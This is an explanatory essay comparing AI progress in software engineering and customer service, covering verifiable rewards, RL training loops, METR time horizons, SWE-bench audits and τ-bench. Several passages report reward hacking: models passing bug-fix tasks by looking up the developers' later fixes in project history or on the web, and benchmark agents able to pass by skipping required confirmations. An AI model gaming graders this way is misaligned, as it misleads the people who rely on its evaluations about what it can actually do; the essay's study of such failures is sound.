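AI companies train today's models in two main stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The results of this second stage depend on the quality of the scores. A computer can score a program by running it, thousands of times an hour if necessary, but nobody has a fast way to score a eulogy. AI should therefore improve faster at programming than at writing eulogies, even if people find the two equally hard.

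The verifiability argument is the main theoretical reason to expect claim A to come true in software first. A task is verifiable if a machine can check its result using few resources.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He notes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

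Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better one earns a slightly better score.

His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and most benchmarks are easy to check. This is partly circular, because researchers rarely build benchmarks out of tasks they can't score. AI could be just as good at some hard-to-check tasks without anyone having measured it.

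Karpathy reached a similar view in a November 2025 post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy asked how much an AI can "practice" a job. Practice requires an environment where the AI can start again, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. The publisher O'Reilly has welcomed this focus but warned that verification might be harder than training the models.

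### One training loop

Suppose the imaginary team's hotel software charges guests for an extra night whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. An AI company could turn this bug into a training task:

1. It copies the project into a sealed-off workspace, as the code stood before anyone fixed the bug, and includes a test that the bug causes to fail.
2. The model makes eight separate attempts at a repair. In each one it reads files, edits code and runs commands.
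3. A grader runs the tests. An attempt scores 1 if the failing test now passes and everything that worked before still works. Otherwise it scores 0.
4. The training algorithm compares the attempts. If two of the eight succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A common algorithm called GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.
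5. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the six failures less likely. Then it moves on to another task.

The numbers are realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 8 to 16 attempts per task and 15 to 50 actions per attempt for this kind of training. A company can repeat the loop on thousands of bugs because no person judges the code.

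However, the loop cannot teach a skill from nothing, because if all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2% or 3% of the time before training it on that task.

The model may also learn to satisfy the grader without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Some models, asked to fix a bug, have looked up later versions of the project in which the developers had already fixed it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important quality of a training task is that it resists such cheating. One of them added that many solutions pass the tests, although some are much better engineered than others. Code is therefore only partly checkable, and training may improve the uncheckable part less.

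### What a perfect checker is worth

Checking also helps after training, when the AI is in use. Suppose an AI succeeds at a task 30% of the time. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%. With a perfect checker, a user can run all ten and keep one that works, which raises the success rate to about 97%. Without a checker, the user can't tell which of the ten answers is right, and picking one at random still succeeds only 30% of the time.

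Ten attempts by the same model usually help less than ten independent attempts would, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If a model always fixes the same three bugs out of ten and never fixes the other seven, its average success rate is 30%, but extra attempts would not fix any more bugs.

Tests also accept some bad work, so a test that is reliable enough for easy tasks can be too unreliable for hard ones. For example, a test might accept every correct attempt and one in ten incorrect ones. If 30% of attempts at a task are correct, about 81% of the accepted attempts will be correct. On a harder task, where only 3% of attempts are correct, less than a quarter of the accepted attempts will be correct.

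### Code compared with customer service

Software has other advantages besides being easy to check. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, along with records of how they changed it. The work is already digital, the rules of a programming language are fixed, and most mistakes can be undone. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) shows how useful reversibility can be in training. Its method returns a project to an earlier state, tries a different action and compares the outcomes to identify which step helped. With equal training time, it scored 5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports.

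Customer service shares some of these advantages:

| Condition | Code | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is right | Tests define correct behaviour, but not good design | Policy usually settles a refund; people disagree about a good apology |
| Speed of checking | Seconds or minutes | A moment for a refund; months to learn whether the customer comes back |
| Accuracy of the check | High if the tests are thorough | Low for satisfaction scores, which also reflect delays and prices |
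| Data | Plentiful and public | Plentiful, but mostly private |
| Reversible mistakes | The team restores an earlier version | The airline can correct a payment but cannot unsay an insult |
| Bounded rules | Fixed by the programming language | Written policies, with exceptions that staff make up as they go |

A refund is nearly as easy to check as a bug fix, because a computer can compare the customer's account with what the policy requires. Customer satisfaction is much harder to score. If an airline rewards its AI for high satisfaction ratings, the AI may learn to hand out refunds that customers aren't owed, and if it rewards closed cases, the AI may learn to end conversations without solving the customer's problem.

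The usual solution is a reward model, a second AI trained on human preferences to estimate how much people would like a response. It can score an apology, though less accurately than a test scores code. In 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every domain, but nothing concrete had shipped when The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported on the rumour in 2026.

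Willison records that in April 2026 Karpathy attributed the rapid progress in programming to checkable rewards and to business customers paying well for the results, which leads AI companies to put most of their people on programming. Customer service is also worth a lot of money, so the commercial reason favours it too.

### How small errors compound

Long tasks are harder than short ones even when every step is easy. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37% (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

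Task length favours the service desk, whereas verifiability favours software. If each step is 99% reliable, a call that takes 15 steps succeeds 86% of the time. A software change that takes an engineer two weeks could easily involve hundreds of steps, so it would succeed much less often at the same reliability.

Yann LeCun has used this reasoning as a general argument against language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, repeats the claim that such models' errors grow exponentially with length but gives no measurements. The calculation assumes that the AI never notices a mistake. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, 99% reliability effectively becomes 99.9%. Programmers' tests make such repairs much easier, which offsets some of the reliability that code loses through length.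 METR's time horizons for coding have also kept doubling, and under this formula each doubling requires the rate of unrepaired errors to halve.

### Assembling general ability from specialists

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler gave a different reason to expect AI to master separate domains first. He expected developers to build many services, each for a bounded task such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, rather than the single agent that most people imagined would do everything. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task that somebody wanted done. The collection as a whole would then have general ability, but no single system would need to have it.

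If Drexler's model is right, AI would master one domain after another, and there might never be a clear date when AGI arrived. To a coworker, Drexler's services would look roughly like Miessler's imitation of a worker, with 319 models behind the scenes. Drexler expected services to automate AI research, so his model does not imply that progress will be slow.

The industry has only partly followed this path. Companies now train one broad model and then give it tools and extra practice for particular jobs, so some breadth came before specialization. A collection of specialized services also has to divide up the work. When a storm shuts an airport, for example, one passenger may need a new flight, a hotel, a refund and reassurance, and the hard part is working out how these fit together.

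Goldfeder and colleagues go further and call human generality an illusion. People, they argue, are good at what evolution required of them and cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program can beat him. They add two technical arguments:

- The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no single learning method is best for every possible problem.
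- Training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity.

They conclude that the same AI should not both predict protein structures and fold laundry. They would rather aim for an AI that can learn to do any human task better than people, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

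The reply is correct but lends the forecast little support. The theorem covers every possible problem, including vast numbers of random ones that nobody will need to solve. Programming, booking flights and arranging a funeral all require reading, planning and some knowledge of people, so one system could be good at all of them. The paper also concedes that a broad system might match a specialist by containing specialized parts. Specialists may well be cheaper, or better for a given budget, which would support claim A but would not establish claim B.

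### Does training in one domain carry over to others?

The strongest argument against the forecast is that training on checkable work may also improve uncheckable work. An agent that fixes thousands of bugs may learn to read instructions carefully, test its assumptions and backtrack when something fails. Those habits are just as useful on an airline's service desk. If they carry over, claim B could prove false soon after claim A proves true.

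Two groups have tested this by training models only on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers, and then evaluating them on other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 14 billion parameters. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a model with 4 billion parameters and 5,000 training problems.

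| Test | Before (%) | After training on maths (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | Huan and colleagues |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | Huan and colleagues |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | Huan and colleagues |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | Huan and colleagues |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | Yin and colleagues |
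| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | Yin and colleagues |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | Yin and colleagues |

Every score rose, and programming rose a lot in both studies even though the training was almost entirely maths. These gains depended heavily on the training method. When Huan and colleagues trained a copy of the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to the same problems, its programming score fell to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell to 42.3%. They also examined more than 20 publicly available models, and most of those that were good at maths had not transferred their gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently.

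Yin and colleagues also trained a copy on 5,000 chat prompts, using a reward model that had no access to correct answers. This copy scored 79.2% on competition maths, almost the same as the copy trained on maths, and 61.2% on conversation, about twice the maths-trained copy's score. This counts against the verifiability argument, because training on a second AI's scores worked almost as well as training with an exact checker for maths, and much better for conversation.

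These were small models writing single replies, though, and AI judges graded the conversations. A thousand chat prompts were enough to produce the whole programming gain, so the training probably brought out skills the model already had. That shortcut may not exist for skills it lacks.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model every 100 steps during maths training. In every test, the model scored above its starting point in maths and below it in other domains. The loss in other domains was only 0.31 percentage points after 100 steps, but the gap between maths and the other domains widened until the model had seen all the training data once.

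*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated statistical bounds on performance on unseen questions. Training on maths improved the bounds in every other domain, while the paper describes transfer from its other sources, including code, as neutral or negative. However, one startup founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't carry over as well. Nobody seems to have a reliable rule for predicting what will carry over.

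The forecast depends most on whether skills gained from long practice at software work carry over to other kinds of work. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that trained once through a set of expert-written coding tasks and then took six outside tests. Its score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 5.0% to 25.0% on SWE-Marathon. It also improved inside two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools) that it had never used in training. This is good evidence that the gains are broad within software, but all six tests involve coding or command-line work, so they don't measure whether the model improved at anything else.

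Even within software, agents trained to fix reported bugs do not reliably get better at writing tests or building libraries, according to *Hybrid-Gym* (2026). The paper also cites a finding that over 70% of real requests to coding agents are for something other than fixing such bugs. Researchers have published much less about transfer from code to unrelated work. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open research involves training agents in one domain, typically code or maths, and reporting gains in that same domain.

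### Two ways the gap could close without transfer

AI companies can also make more work checkable. Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, makes checking easier. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in training tasks based on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, many of them set in copies of real business software. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, a large company could cover a lot of office work within a few years, and software's lead might last only until then.

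Automated coding could also speed up AI research. Suppose that in mid-2028, when Kokotajlo expects automated coders, general intelligence still needs ten years of research, and half of that work is coding. If AI made the coding ten times as fast, the research would take five and a half years. General intelligence would then arrive around the end of 2033 instead of 2038, and claim C would be false. Making the coding infinitely fast would save only another six months, because the other half of the work would still take five years. The speed-up would be much larger if AI also learned to choose and interpret experiments.

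Some research is already easy enough to check that AI agents can run the experiments. Karpathy built a system in which an agent runs hundreds of small experiments on training a language model, and Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant on his company's software. According to Willison, about 120 automated experiments made the program 53% faster at its main job, with 974 existing tests to catch changes that broke it. Speed is very easy to measure, but an experiment on whether an AI has become wiser would be harder to score.

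### What each theory predicts

If verifiability decides the order, AI in customer service would handle refunds, bookings and record changes well several years before it handled customers' grief and anger well. A domain would improve suddenly once somebody built a good grader for it. Odd failures would persist in everyday matters that nobody trains for. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, mentions models that are superb at code but suggest walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

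If compounding errors matter more, the length of a task should predict failure better than its subject. AI would complete short calls reliably while still failing at long software projects. It would improve fastest at long tasks in the domains with the best ways to catch mistakes.

In Drexler's model, broad ability will come from adding and connecting services, with no single AI model doing well at everything. If the case for specialization is right, a specialist will keep beating a broad model of the same cost, even as both improve. That case would look much weaker if companies kept replacing their specialist systems with the latest general model.

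If skills transfer between domains, a model that gets better at coding should also get better at customer service without training on it, and its weakest abilities should improve along with its strongest. If automated research closes the gap, progress should accelerate after AI takes over coding, even in domains where companies have added no new training tasks.

Marcus has proposed that language models have "broad, shallow intelligence", meaning they can attempt almost any task but do very few reliably. On that view, AI should keep failing at unfamiliar problems even in software, where it has had the most practice and the best grading.

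## Benchmarks of software engineering

If the verifiability argument is right, claim A should come true in software first. Researchers test AI's ability at software work mainly in two ways. Repository benchmarks measure whether an AI can repair or extend a real program. Time horizons measure how long the tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person.

### How a repository benchmark works

Developers of public software projects keep records of the problems users report, known as issues, and of the code they wrote to fix them. In 2023 researchers, several of them at Princeton, turned 2,294 of these records into a benchmark called SWE-bench. For each task, an AI receives the text of an issue and the whole code base as it stood before the fix. It has to find the fault, which may be in any of thousands of files, and submit a patch, or set of changes to the code.

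The grader then scores the patch as in the hotel-bug training task, but with tests the AI cannot see. There is no partial credit, according to Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, a guide to a later benchmark with the same scoring. A repair that handles nine cases out of ten therefore scores zero.

The tests usually come from the same change in which a developer fixed the problem. The benchmark's creators therefore don't have to write thousands of tests, but the developer wrote the tests to check one fix and may not have considered others that would work equally well.

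The best model in 2023 resolved 1.96% of the issues in SWE-bench. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had reviewed for fairness, and by early 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. Better models account for only part of the difference, because the reviewed tasks were fairer and the harnesses had improved. The 2023 models wrote a patch in one attempt from a selection of files, whereas later agents could search the code, run it and try again.

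### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped using its own reviewed set in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. It found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 of them (59.4%), according to a summary by the blog Useful Machines. The tasks also came from public projects that AI companies use as training data, so a model might have seen the answers.

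The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked problems that a good model often failed. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the set. A model that solved every task except those would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months, so the benchmark could measure very little further improvement.

OpenAI recommended that researchers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI audited that benchmark as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated each one, and five experienced software engineers independently reviewed it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agent-assisted review counts 200 broken tasks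 and the engineers count 249, or 34.1% of the public set. They found four main faults:

- Some tests are too strict. They might reject a correct patch because it gives a function a different name from the one the developers chose.
- Some descriptions leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Some tests are too weak and let an unfinished repair pass.
- Some descriptions are misleading and point the model towards the wrong behaviour.

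OpenAI attributes these faults to developers often settling what an issue means in long conversations, so that the written description, the final code and the tests don't always match. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%.

The best scores are suspiciously high for such a faulty benchmark. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and a good patch can still pass those. In the other faulty tasks, 24.7% of the total, a good patch could easily fail. The best model failed only 19.7% of all the tasks, so it must have passed at least 5% of them despite tests or descriptions that the engineers considered unfair. It may have guessed the missing details or known the real fix.

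The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, examined the successful attempts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max. In 63% of them, the model had looked up the fix in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

That drop is smaller than you would expect from the 63%. The model had looked up the fix in about 55% of all tasks, but it lost only 14 points when it couldn't. If its other successes were unaffected, it could still solve about three quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up, although it may have remembered some of those fixes from training. Strict tests understate models' ability, while weak tests and copied answers overstate it. SWE-bench Pro is therefore a poor way to rank the leading models, whose scores are close together, but it is good evidence that AI can usually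 fix a well-described fault in a large program.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark does not reveal how much work the AI can do, since it depends on how hard the tasks are. METR instead expresses a model's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours.
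2. An AI agent makes six independent attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The length of task at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR finds the 80% horizon in the same way.

If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

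One of the longer tasks is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also excludes long tasks that are made up of many short ones. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems, for example, counts as a one-hour task.

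Horizons have grown enormously since 2019:

| Model | Released or measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

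The GPT-2 value comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which used the original set of tasks. The next four come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. The original paper found a doubling time of seven months since 2019.

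### Why the latest time horizons are uncertain

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it does not have enough tasks that long. The last value in the table below that limit is therefore about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.6. The blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that the latest frontier model as of December 2026 was GPT-6.2 Astra, which he thought was more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful.

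Even below the ceiling, the values depend on METR's choices. When it adopted the larger set of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate of Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

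The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to account for this. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate is therefore much better established than any single horizon, unless METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

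METR also searches the attempts for reward hacks, in which an agent cheats to pass a task, and several people review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. Their decisions matter most on long tasks, where METR has the least data. If an agent passes three of six attempts at a 16-hour task and reviewers reject one of the passes, its success rate on that task falls from 50% to 33%.

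### How long a task AI can do reliably

Success rates of 80% and above are more relevant to claim A than a rate of 50%, because few employers would keep an engineer whose work failed half the time. Horizons are far shorter at those higher rates.

On the older set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two values are enough to work out the rest of the curve:

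1. At 289 minutes the odds of success are 1 to 1. At 27 minutes they are 4 to 1.
2. Going from 289 minutes to 27 means halving the task about 3.4 times, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.5.
3. A success rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 7.3 halvings.
4. Halving 289 minutes 7.3 times leaves about 2 minutes.

| Success rate | Odds | Length of task | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
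| 50% | 1 to 1 | 289 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | About 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last two rows hold only if the curve keeps its shape for very short tasks, and it may not. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. If this is also true of Opus 4.5, its success rate would barely change over that range, and a small error in the rate could move the 95% horizon from 2 minutes to 30 or from 30 to 2. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because estimating one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken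 tasks could distort the result.

An average success rate also hides how consistently AI performs on individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded at every attempt on about a third and failed at every attempt on another third. Its overall success rate was about 50%, but an engineer who could tell in advance which tasks it always gets right could rely on it for those.

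### Long projects and unclear requirements

METR's tasks are less messy than real work, because they have clear instructions and automatic scoring and require no knowledge of a particular company. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of only running tests.

In 2026 METR also tried AI on a long project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a highly optimized version and a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the models made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% gain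 in speed takes people 16 hours of work and costs about $2,500, so $10,000 would buy about a 4% gain from people.

Poor grading can't explain this result, because training speed is very easy to measure. Good grading makes it quick to reject bad ideas, but somebody still has to think of good ones, and the contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Lütke's agents did far better at speeding up Shopify's software, but people had probably already found most of the easy improvements to the speedrun.

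METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its evaluations in November 2026, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models had to design a new test of AI, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is ordinary software work, but software engineers need similar judgement to decide what is worth building.

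In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside two AI companies to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He finds that AI, at an 80% success rate, handles real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for impossible tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that METR's trend would predict tasks 33 times longer for OpenAI.

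Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. If so, vague instructions and other complications would account for the remaining factor of about three. The factor of 33 is also uncertain because Naam's prediction uses a general index of AI ability to estimate horizons that METR has not measured. His comparison is still a good reason not to equate an hour on the benchmark with an hour of an experienced engineer's work.

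### Claim A for software

The benchmarks cover a fairly wide range of coding. SWE-bench tests repairs and new features, METR's tasks add machine learning and cybersecurity, and Terminal-Bench covers jobs that engineers do by typing commands, such as configuring a server. The benchmarks cover much less of the imaginary hotel team's other work, such as planning releases and working out what the hotel staff want, and an AI could get the top score on all three without asking a customer any questions.

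METR's work provides better evidence about unfamiliar cases than the public SWE-bench tasks do, because METR keeps many of its tasks private. SWE-bench Pro also has 276 tasks from private code, which a model is much less likely to have seen. But an unfamiliar task with clear instructions is still easier than the hotel team's problem with the withdrawn component.

The evidence for claim A is strongest for task length. The hotel team's hardest job was a change that takes an engineer two weeks, or about 80 working hours. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 80 takes 2.7 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach a 50% success rate on such changes around January 2027.

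Requiring 95% reliability delays that date considerably. By a rough estimate, Opus 4.5 could do 2-minute tasks with 95% reliability in November 2025. Reaching 80 hours would take about 11.3 doublings, or until about August 2029. If an engineer who knows the project works ten times as fast as the people METR timed, AI would need another 3.3 doublings, which would move the date to autumn 2030. Both dates assume that growth continues at the same speed and that the curve keeps its shape. They fall close to the end of claim A's "several years", so a modest slowdown could make the claim false at 95% reliability. AI would reach 80 hours at 80% reliability much sooner.

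The benchmarks are least informative about how much supervision an AI needs. In claim A's version of the software team, an engineer checks only the few changes that the AI marks as risky, but an AI gets no credit on SWE-bench or in METR's time horizons for recognizing that its own patch might be wrong. An AI that failed one time in five and flagged every failure could need less supervision than one that failed one time in twenty without warning.

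## Benchmarks of customer service

Customers are less predictable than the programs an agent runs. They may forget a booking number, ask for something the rules forbid or change their mind halfway through. The best-known customer-service benchmark is τ-bench (tau-bench, for "tool-agent-user"). Sierra, which created it, builds customer-service agents and so has a commercial interest in the results.

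### One task in τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline whose database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one airline task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change a flight:

1. A language model plays the customer. It has hidden instructions about who it is, what it wants and what it prefers, and it begins by asking for the change.
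2. The agent gets the customer's ID and reservation number and looks up the booking.
3. The agent has a written policy under which nobody may change a basic economy flight. The booking software doesn't enforce this rule, so the agent could make the change by mistake. It has to refuse.
4. The agent can offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. The policy allows this within 24 hours of booking, if the airline cancelled the flight, or if the customer has insurance that covers the reason.
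5. The agent lists the details, waits for a clear yes, and then cancels and rebooks.
6. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. In some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts, such as a price. The agent scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

Scoring only the result is quick and objective, and it lets the wording of the conversation vary between attempts. But Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the policy by skipping the customer's confirmation and still pass. If the right response is to refuse, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that did nothing could also pass.

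GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Those scores are out of date, but one of the experiments is still useful. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy, GPT-4o's airline score fell from 33% to 11%, while its shop score fell only from 61% to 57%. The model could apparently guess most of the shop's rules because they are close to common sense. A high shop score is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow an unusual rule.

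### Success every time or at least once

Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimates for that task are:

- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)
- pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

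C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A benchmark's overall score is the average across its tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those trials, 15 contain only successes, so the estimated pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The agent failed only twice, so any four trials include at least two successes, and its pass@4 is 100%.

| Attempts (*k*) | pass^k | pass@k |
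|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 21% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 100% |

A programmer can often rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, if tests can identify a working attempt. An airline service desk can't rely on it because the passenger has only one conversation, nobody has an answer key to check it against, and someone else may already have taken a wrongly cancelled seat.

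The share of passengers the agent helps is pass^1, its ordinary success rate. pass^k helps the airline decide which kinds of request it can safely hand over to the agent. If an agent always succeeds at three quarters of its tasks and always fails at the others, its pass^4 is 75%, and the airline can send those other tasks to people. If an agent has a 75% chance of success at every task, its pass^4 is only 32%, and the airline can't tell which calls will go wrong.

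GPT-4o was somewhere between these two cases. Its pass^8 in the shop was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have got a fair number of tasks right almost every time.

### When the customer has to act

In technical support, the customer has to do some of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company where the agent controls the customer's account and the simulated customer controls a simulated phone. If mobile data isn't working, the agent may need to enable roaming and get the customer to turn off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the phone works.

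GPT-4.1 completed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks but only 34% of the telecom tasks. To find out why, Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone directly. GPT-4.1 then did 18 percentage points better, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did 25 points better. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding another person rather than from diagnosing the phone's problem.

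Success also fell close to zero when a repair needed more than seven actions, as would be expected if errors compound. It remained low on the longest repairs even when the agent controlled the phone, so communication can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the simulated customers had personalities. One was a 64-year-old retired librarian who got flustered by technical terms and shared information only when asked. Agents tended to do worse with her than with a patient office administrator who was comfortable with her phone. But they did no better with customers who had no described personality than with the librarian, so her nervousness may not have been the main reason they did worse.

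### Phone calls and larger rulebooks

Sierra released the next version, τ³-bench, on 18 March 2026, according to Barres's website. It corrects some older tasks and adds tests of voice calls and of working with large collections of company documents.

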